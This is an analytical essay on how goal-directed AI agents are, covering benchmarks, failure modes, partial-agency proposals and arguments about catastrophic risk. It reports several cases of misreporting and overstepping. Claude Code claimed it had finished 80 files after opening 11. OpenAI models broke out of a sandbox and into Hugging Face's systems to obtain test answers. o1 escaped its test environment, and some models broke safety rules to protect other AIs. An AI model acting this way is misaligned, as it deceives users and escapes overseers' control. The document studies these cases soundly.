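In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that many of its failures came from lacking an ability the task required, not from slips that another attempt would have avoided.

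### Freelance projects and open-ended work

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on work closer to an ordinary job, using 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay in fields such as architecture, game development and video. Human reviewers judge whether an agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Poor quality was the most common fault, but agents also often handed in incomplete work, such as videos far shorter than the client had asked for.

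Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the leading agent still fell short on most projects.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, models designed evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of them useful, although the best designs rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes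 a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

Figures from OpenAI show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports on research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to agents. In October 2026, agents finished 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The best agents had about the same success rate on METR's tasks that would take a person a week. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the improvement may not all come from better agents.

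*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the figure for Google's. Some of the difference comes from the tasks. METR writes tasks that a newcomer could start without further background, while a colleague's request may depend on conversations the agent never saw, or may be impossible. But when Hong (2026) tried six models on real work at the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

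One explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can't easily score a research direction or a philosophical argument. If so, agents become good at pursuing the kinds of goals they have trained on, and only some of that skill carries over to other goals. But this can't be the whole explanation. Developers can test the code that runs finished models, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 25 per cent of requests to write it, compared with 79 per cent of requests to monitor training runs for problems.

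### Looping, derailing, drifting and stopping early

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability, because its goal only weakly influences what it does, or because something in the text triggers a habit. Different experiments could distinguish these causes. If the agent lacks an ability, a stronger model should succeed from the same point. If the goal's influence is weak, encouragement should help, as it did for one of the models stacking blocks in Everitt and colleagues' tests. If a habit is the cause, removing the trigger should help even though the task gets no easier.

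Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tried to measure some of these qualities separately, with short artificial tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software tasks, but this may simply be because better models do better on both.

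Looping is the failure most like the wasp's. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics competition. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same passage of about 30 words at least 20 times. Looping was common at low temperature, where a model nearly always chooses the most probable next token.

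| Comparison | Share of responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, against 32 billion | 76% against 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, against the larger model that taught it | 30% against 4% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B on hard problems, against easy ones | 51% against 13% |

The small models in the table are distilled, which means they were trained to imitate a larger model's output. The larger model, or teacher, rarely looped, so the student can't have copied the looping from it. Pipis and colleagues suggest that looping arises because some steps are harder to learn than others. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. The student has learned that a new step is due but not which of five is correct, so it splits the 70 per cent evenly and gives each step 14 per cent.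 Restating the fact still has 30 per cent, which makes it the most probable choice. The student restates the fact, returns to the same point, and restates it again.

If *p* is the chance of the easy action and the student can't tell *n* hard actions apart, each hard action has a probability of (1 − *p*)/*n*. When *p* is 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to trap the student, because each hard action then has a probability of about 0.23, which is lower than the easy action's.

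The student seems to start looping because it lacks the skill to take the next step. When the teacher was given the student's text from just before a loop, it made substantial progress. Once a loop has begun, each repetition makes the student more confident in repeating the passage again. Adding randomness breaks most loops, but the student's answers remain longer than the teacher's because it still can't choose the right step.

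The student may also loop even when it makes progress. On one counting problem, it repeatedly made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. Unlike a purely repetitive routine, it noticed that something was wrong, but its correction led back to the same error.

Some loops come from the scaffold rather than the model. An automated search of 6,549 agent projects, followed by manual checks, found 68 faults in 47 of them that could make an agent repeat its steps without limit because the scaffold had no effective stopping rule. An engineer could fix these faults without changing the model.

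Derailment is harder to classify. In Vending-Bench, a simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried, but every model had some runs that derailed. In one, Sonnet acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet wrote to the FBI to report the charges as a cybercrime.

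Sonnet had shown in other runs that it could manage the business, so it did not lack the basic skills. Its breakdowns also did not coincide with the context window filling up, which suggests that limited memory was not the cause. It may have been unable to recover from a false belief, or its own complaints may have led it to continue a familiar kind of story, in which a wronged customer writes increasingly angry letters. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by inserting the correct delivery date at the point where the run went wrong. Sonnet should then go back to selling drinks if the false belief was the problem, but it might keep writing to the FBI if it was continuing the story.

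Goal drift is more gradual. Arike and colleagues (2025) gave each language model agent a goal in its prompt, had it trade in a simulated stock market, and exposed it to pressures that favoured a competing goal. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text as it got longer.

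That points to habit, since an agent that has bought one kind of share fifty times has a long record to imitate. But the agent would behave similarly if the goal's influence faded as the prompt got further away. One could separate the two explanations by putting an equally long stretch of unrelated text between the prompt and the decision. The agent would still drift from its goal if distance were the cause, but not if it had been imitating its earlier purchases.

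Some advanced models stop before the work is done and report that they have finished. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that it had finished all 80 but had opened only 11. In April 2026, an engineering director at the chipmaker AMD audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the tool often cut its reasoning short and chose the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

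A model that can open 11 files can presumably open a twelfth, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of ability. Training or the developer's settings seem to have favoured something else over the goal in the prompt, such as brevity or a report that pleases the reader. One could test this by telling the agent in advance that a program will count the files it opens. If it then does the work, it had the ability all along. If it briefly opens every file without reading any, it is working to pass the check rather than to meet the user's goal.

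A model can therefore pursue a good score strongly while pursuing the user's task weakly. Nolan also recounts how OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking skills, broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes this to a model inferring that the test answers might be there. Nobody directed the attack, which required an unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. The models do not seem to have lacked persistence, and their behavior fits Christiano's prediction that competent systems may come to want reward or something correlated with it.

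### Slow to start, quick to improve

The history of AI agents supports part of the reflex view. GPT-4 did not become a reliable agent when developers gave it a goal and ran it in a loop, and they have since spent years working on training, tasks, tools and checks. Hägele and colleagues expect optimising systems to take considerable effort to build, which fits this history better than the idea that goal pursuit comes automatically with intelligence.

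But developers have mostly put their effort into doing more of what already worked. They did not need a new theory of agency to get from tasks of 50 minutes to tasks of a week. They rewarded successful attempts, on more tasks and with more computing, and horizons kept doubling. The loop was never the hard part, since one of the scaffolds METR uses is ReAct, a simple cycle of reasoning and action that is older than AutoGPT. Most of the improvement must therefore lie in the models.

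Effort is also less of a barrier once a developer has trained an agent, because that agent can take on a new goal from one line of text, and a company that wants another agent doesn't have to train one from scratch. How much customers will pay weakens the case that expense will keep strong agents rare. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

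The two readings still lead to different predictions about open-ended work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company already has a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If the skills that agents learn on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones, more of the same training may be enough to reach that goal. If they don't, developers will have to find ways to reward good judgement, and each new kind of open-ended work could take years of separate effort.

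## Whether partial agency is easy to build and stays partial

Developers have spent years training agents to persist. Someone could also try to build a system that pursues an outcome by some means but never by others. That would make AI safer only if the limits survive training, owners don't keep removing them, and the remaining agency is too weak to do serious harm.

### A predictor that leaves the world alone

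A forecaster can improve its record by making its forecasts more accurate or by influencing events so that they match what it predicted. People almost always want only the first. In *Partial Agency*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2019) asks how training produces this kind of "partial agency", in which a system uses only some of the routes to its goal. Demski tentatively concludes that training favours partial agency by default. Demski had previously tended to assume that agents drift toward "full agency", using every route to their goal, and that attempts to close a route would fail.

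Predictors are usually trained on one question at a time. Suppose a network could give a slightly worse answer today that makes tomorrow's question easier, losing 1 point today and gaining 5 tomorrow. The network would gain 4 points overall, but today's weight update weakens the parts that produced the worse answer, and tomorrow's strengthens the parts that answered the easier question well. Some of those parts did nothing to make the question easier. They gain the 5 points without losing the 1, so they outgrow the parts that manipulate the questions until the manipulation stops.

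In symbols, let the loss L depend on the answers *a* and on the data *x*, which the answers can influence. The full effect of changing an answer is

dL/d*a* = ∂L/∂*a* + (∂L/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*a*).

Training on one question at a time follows the first term and ignores the second, the effect of shaping the data. Reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, but it usually divides experience into episodes or gives distant rewards little weight, so it also ignores effects that come late enough.

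Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens when nothing blocks the second route. One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, so the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that a forecast of *p* makes the real chance of a run

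*f*(*p*) = 0.15 + 0.25*p*.

A forecast of 20 per cent is then accurate, because it leads to a 20 per cent chance. A standard scoring rule gives the forecaster an average penalty of

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*².

When forecasts can't influence events, this rule rewards honesty. Here, however, the accurate forecast has a penalty of 0.160, while a forecast of 5 per cent has the lowest possible penalty, 0.149. A system that picks its forecast for the best score will therefore announce 5 per cent, although the real chance is then about 16 per cent. The low forecast scores better because it calms readers, which makes the event less likely and so easier to predict.

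Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, when a forecast can influence the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the accurate one. For yes-or-no questions where this influence is limited, a better scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. No rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes.

Changing the training works better than changing the score. Suppose developers repeatedly retrain the system to match the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, as if those forecasts had no effect on them. Its forecast starts at 5 per cent, moves to 16, then 19, and settles at 20. This is Demski's block in practice, since training fits the forecasts to outcomes without rewarding the system for influencing those outcomes.

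An accurate predictor can still do harm. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all accurate once readers have reacted. Retraining moves any forecast below 60 to 10 and any forecast above 60 to 90. The system may therefore settle on the forecast that makes a run likely without trying to cause one, and nothing in its training favours the less harmful one.

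### How the block leaks

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how easily a learner trained only for immediate reward can start acting for later reward. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. Training counted only the current round, so the learner should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

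The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, although the reward for each round was unchanged. Each learner's own training still ignored the future, but learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them and cooperation spread.

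One common learning method failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last choice, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which lost half a point. Cooperation therefore looked better, although defecting would have earned more in any single round.

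To close the route again, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the game, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. This mostly worked, though in one setting up to 20 per cent of choices were still cooperative. It did not work well in a simulated news service that predicted which articles users would click. The outer loop made this system more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The outer loop did not speed up these changes among systems less than 60 per cent accurate, so a block that works for a weak system may fail for a stronger one.

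These were small simulations, but companies often have a similar outer loop. If a company trains a recommender one click at a time and then keeps whichever version held users' attention best over a month, it selects for the long-term effects that the training left out.

Participants in the online discussion of Demski's essay suggested another way partial agency might not stay partial. A network that learned to search for good answers might end up with the goal of lowering the number in the computer's memory that records its error. It would answer questions well until it found a way to overwrite that number. Another participant thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the computer, and training tends to produce simpler goals. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency while "the rules of the game remain intact", and accepted that a very intelligent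 system might change them.

### Bounded services and advice

Demski's block limits what a predictor gains from influencing the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead proposes limiting AI systems by the jobs they do. Many systems would each provide a bounded service, and one of these services would be developing new ones. Drexler's main example is translation. A translator could use deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise it hard for quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something else counts as waste.

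Advice is harder to keep within bounds, because an adviser can get results by manipulating the client. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if the client follows it, and the client has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. An adviser rewarded for results has an expected reward of 5. If it plays down the risks and raises the chance to 90 per cent, its expected reward rises to 9. Drexler would instead reward advice for the value it would have if the client followed it. That value is 10 in both cases, so hiding the risks does not increase the reward.

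The condition is easy to state, but a developer may have reasons to drop it. Drexler expects competition to favour appealing advice even when it is harmful, just as it favours news stories that get attention. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that something similar happens when developers train assistants to please people. This training makes the model's answers depend on their likely effects, which leads to flattery and to goals that nobody intended.

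In a retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the services model fitted reality quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything his original report anticipated. Companies do sell AI as services, including agents. But many of these services often use the same general model, so the limits of each service depend more on its prompt and permissions than on what the model has learned to do.

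### Scientist AI

The neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more thorough separation in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations without acting to please people or bring anything about. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness and increase intelligence.

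The central component, the Predictor, estimates how probable statements are. Two features of its training are meant to keep goals out.

- The training data separate facts from what people say. "The bridge is safe" and "the builder wrote that the bridge is safe" are different statements, and the second is only evidence for the first. When someone in the data expresses a wish, the Predictor should treat it as a fact to explain and not as a wish to adopt.
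- The effects of a prediction after its release do not feed back into the training. This is a deliberate version of the block that Demski found in ordinary supervised learning.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that training is unlikely to produce an agent by accident because agents are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. This argument has the same weakness as the claim that optimisers have measure zero. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so its details matter far more than how rare agents are among possible predictors.

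In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument about those details, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). LawZero argues that a predictor trained this way can honestly forecast what agents will do, and what their actions will cause, without choosing its own outputs to achieve a goal. This clearly improves on the 2025 proposal, which gave less explanation of why the separation should hold. But the argument applies only to a system whose training comes close enough to its objective, and Krueger and colleagues' learners show how a small change in the training process can bring back an incentive that the objective leaves out.

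A predictor can also become part of an agent. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using the Predictor to supervise an agent. When the agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other controls can then stop the installation. But someone else could run a similar predictor in a loop and carry out whichever action it rates most likely to bring about some result. The whole system would then be goal-directed. A scaffold can do the same with a language model. *Tools want to become agents* adds that even a system that only writes plans may recommend being turned into an agent, because the best plan for its owner may be to put the AI system itself to work.

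### Turning agency down

Boddy and Joseph, in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, accept that people will build agents and propose measuring and limiting three qualities of those agents. Preference rigidity is how far an agent keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking, and goal persistence is how long it keeps trying after setbacks.

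They would control each quality with an "agency slider". A probe would read the quality's level from the model's activations, and software would adjust those activations until the reading matched the chosen level. An agent in a power station might have low rigidity, low independence and high persistence, so that it works reliably and still defers to people. Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban agents above a certain level. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

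The idea builds on a working dashboard that changes a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and income. Nobody has shown that sliders for agency would work, and Boddy and Joseph say they need testing. In the Sokoban experiments, some of what the probes detected had little effect on the agent's behaviour, so a slider could show low persistence while the agent persisted. A scaffold could also undo the setting, because a few lines of code can repeat the goal and call the model again if it gives up after one failure.

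### Moderate agency or more of it

Limited agents can be built, at least for narrow jobs, but their owners still have to want the limits. Grace argues that they often will. People pay for goal-directed systems because they can hand over an objective and leave the strategy to the machine. But if a maximiser does great damage whenever its goal differs slightly from its owner's, owners will see smaller versions of that damage long before any catastrophe and will prefer less goal-directed systems. Grace compares these owners to employers who would rather have staff who follow the rules than staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

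Invented figures show how the argument works.

| Type of agent | Benefit to owner | Cost to owner | Cost to others | Owner's net gain | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Plans within limits | 80 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Takes every effective opportunity | 90 | 45 | 100 | 45 | −55 |

The owner chooses the agent that plans within limits, although society as a whole would be better off with fixed rules. Grace accepts that markets will probably produce more agency than is good for society. The owner's choice also depends on how well developers can control their systems. If better control methods cut the owner's cost in the last row to 15, the owner would gain 75 and switch to the most aggressive agent, even if it harmed other people as much as before.

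In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that competition will push AI systems much further toward agency. Gwern defines a tool as a system that only supplies information, leaving people to approve and carry out every action. Those people become a bottleneck. If human checks take up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If staff account for half of the delay at a trading firm, for example, better software can at most double the firm's speed.

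People may also make the results worse. When chess players first teamed up with computers, the players chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern says, teams increasingly won because the human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think, and which experiment to run to learn the most. And since an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

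That last step compares the best possible systems, and it assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. A buyer has to compare the agents and tools that are for sale, including the harm their mistakes cause. Developers also combine the two by adding reinforcement learning to a model that pre-training has already made capable. Gwern agrees that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

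Drexler replies that the argument from speed applies mainly to tactics. Missile defence and financial trading leave no time for human approval, but a government or company can spend months choosing a strategy. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options, and the people in charge have every reason to make the choice themselves. One objection is that an individual who just wants more money may happily hand the whole job to an agent.

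The two arguments partly concern different limits. The bottleneck Gwern describes is a reason to let agents work without approval, which makes them more independent. Because of the side effects Grace describes, there is also reason to restrict the means agents use to pursue a goal. A company can do both by letting an agent work alone all night with narrow permissions.

### Grace's signs, four years on

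In 2022 Grace described what people would see if the pressure toward strongly goal-directed AI were weak. Demand would be mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, an image generator, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Training would never produce an agent unexpectedly, and nobody would see an incoherent AI system make itself more coherent.

The prediction about demand has held up worst. Many people still use AI for answers, text and pictures, but the leading developers also compete to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says they do so because users want agents and building them makes business sense. OpenAI's own researchers use agents heavily, which supports this. Even AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, has since said that AI systems with preferences will probably often be more commercially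 desirable than tools.

However, customers mostly buy agents that take their goal from a prompt and stop when the task is over, rather than maximisers. This is the moderate agency Grace expected them to prefer. But the trend toward longer tasks shows that customers want more persistence than the systems of 2022 had.

Whether agents have arisen unexpectedly depends on what counts as an agent. Gwern had considered unexpected agents a mostly theoretical worry until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. *AI Safety* suggests that such imitation may also explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did nothing for the user's goal. Developers have since trained agents on purpose, and the surprises have come from how those agents behave. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair some faulty tests,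 and later OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. These cases count against Grace's picture of AI systems that rarely do anything shocking, but none of them clearly shows a model that acquired a lasting goal of its own by accident.

Grace's last sign still holds, since there is no clear case of a system finding contradictions in its own preferences and removing them. Larger language models make more consistent choices, but that consistency came from training. The lack of a clear case is only modest support for Grace, because until recently few systems had the opportunity to revise their own preferences. Agents now do part of the research at OpenAI, so they have more influence over their successors.

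### How much agency would be dangerous

Grace points out that the case for risk doesn't estimate how strong the pressure toward stronger agency is, or how much agency would make disaster likely. Even if the pressure is real, we can't infer either disaster or safety from it without both estimates.

The threshold also depends on a system's goals and how far ahead they extend. Grace gives the example of someone who mainly wants to win a timed game of chess and so has no reason to spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess. An agent that cared only about the next ten minutes could be highly consistent and still harmless to most people.

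Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI researchers, defended the case for serious risk from AI in a 2022 response to Grace. That case doesn't depend on AI systems being perfect maximisers. People have contradictory preferences, abandon projects and work against one another, yet they have taken over most of the habitable land and driven many other species to extinction, usually without intending to. A large population of AI systems could likewise displace people if the systems were much more capable than humans and pursued their various goals fairly persistently.

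This reply shows that inconsistency alone does not make a system safe. The comparison with humans leaves the threshold uncertain, though, because people can for now inspect AI systems, retrain them and decide what they are allowed to do, while other species could do none of this to people. A system that passes up many effective ways to reach its goal might also pass up those that involve displacing people.

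Thorstad questions a different part of the argument, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad separates three often conflated claims: (1) power would help many agents reach their goals, (2) many agents will therefore pursue power, and (3) they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. The first is plausible, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the third.

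Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping more outcomes available. For example, a robot might be able to switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best in three cases out of four.

Thorstad's answer is to add more ways of being switched off. Suppose we replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a set of 12 states in which the robot harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. Now 12 of the 15 final outcomes are in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning the robot will probably go there. If that is right, the danger is easy to avoid. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between the 12 states, then counting outcomes was never a good guide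 to what agents will want. Bengio's argument about how rare agents are has the same fault, although its conclusion favors safety.

Thorstad is less convincing about what training produces. He is optimistic partly because language models understand human values much better than the simple agents in earlier experiments did. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave good reasons. He also thought a language model was unlikely to repeat the mistake of the small agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened, since any current model could explain why that was a mistake. But GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys in some of Arghal and colleagues' mazes, so being able to explain a mistake evidently doesn't prevent a language model from making it.

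Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments for catastrophe fail, not that AI systems are safe. There is probably no single threshold of agency at which AI systems become dangerous, because smaller harms require less agency. The models that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so only to get the answers to a test. Causing that serious security breach took enough skill and persistence to get past the obstacles in one task, but it didn't require consistent preferences or plans for the distant future.
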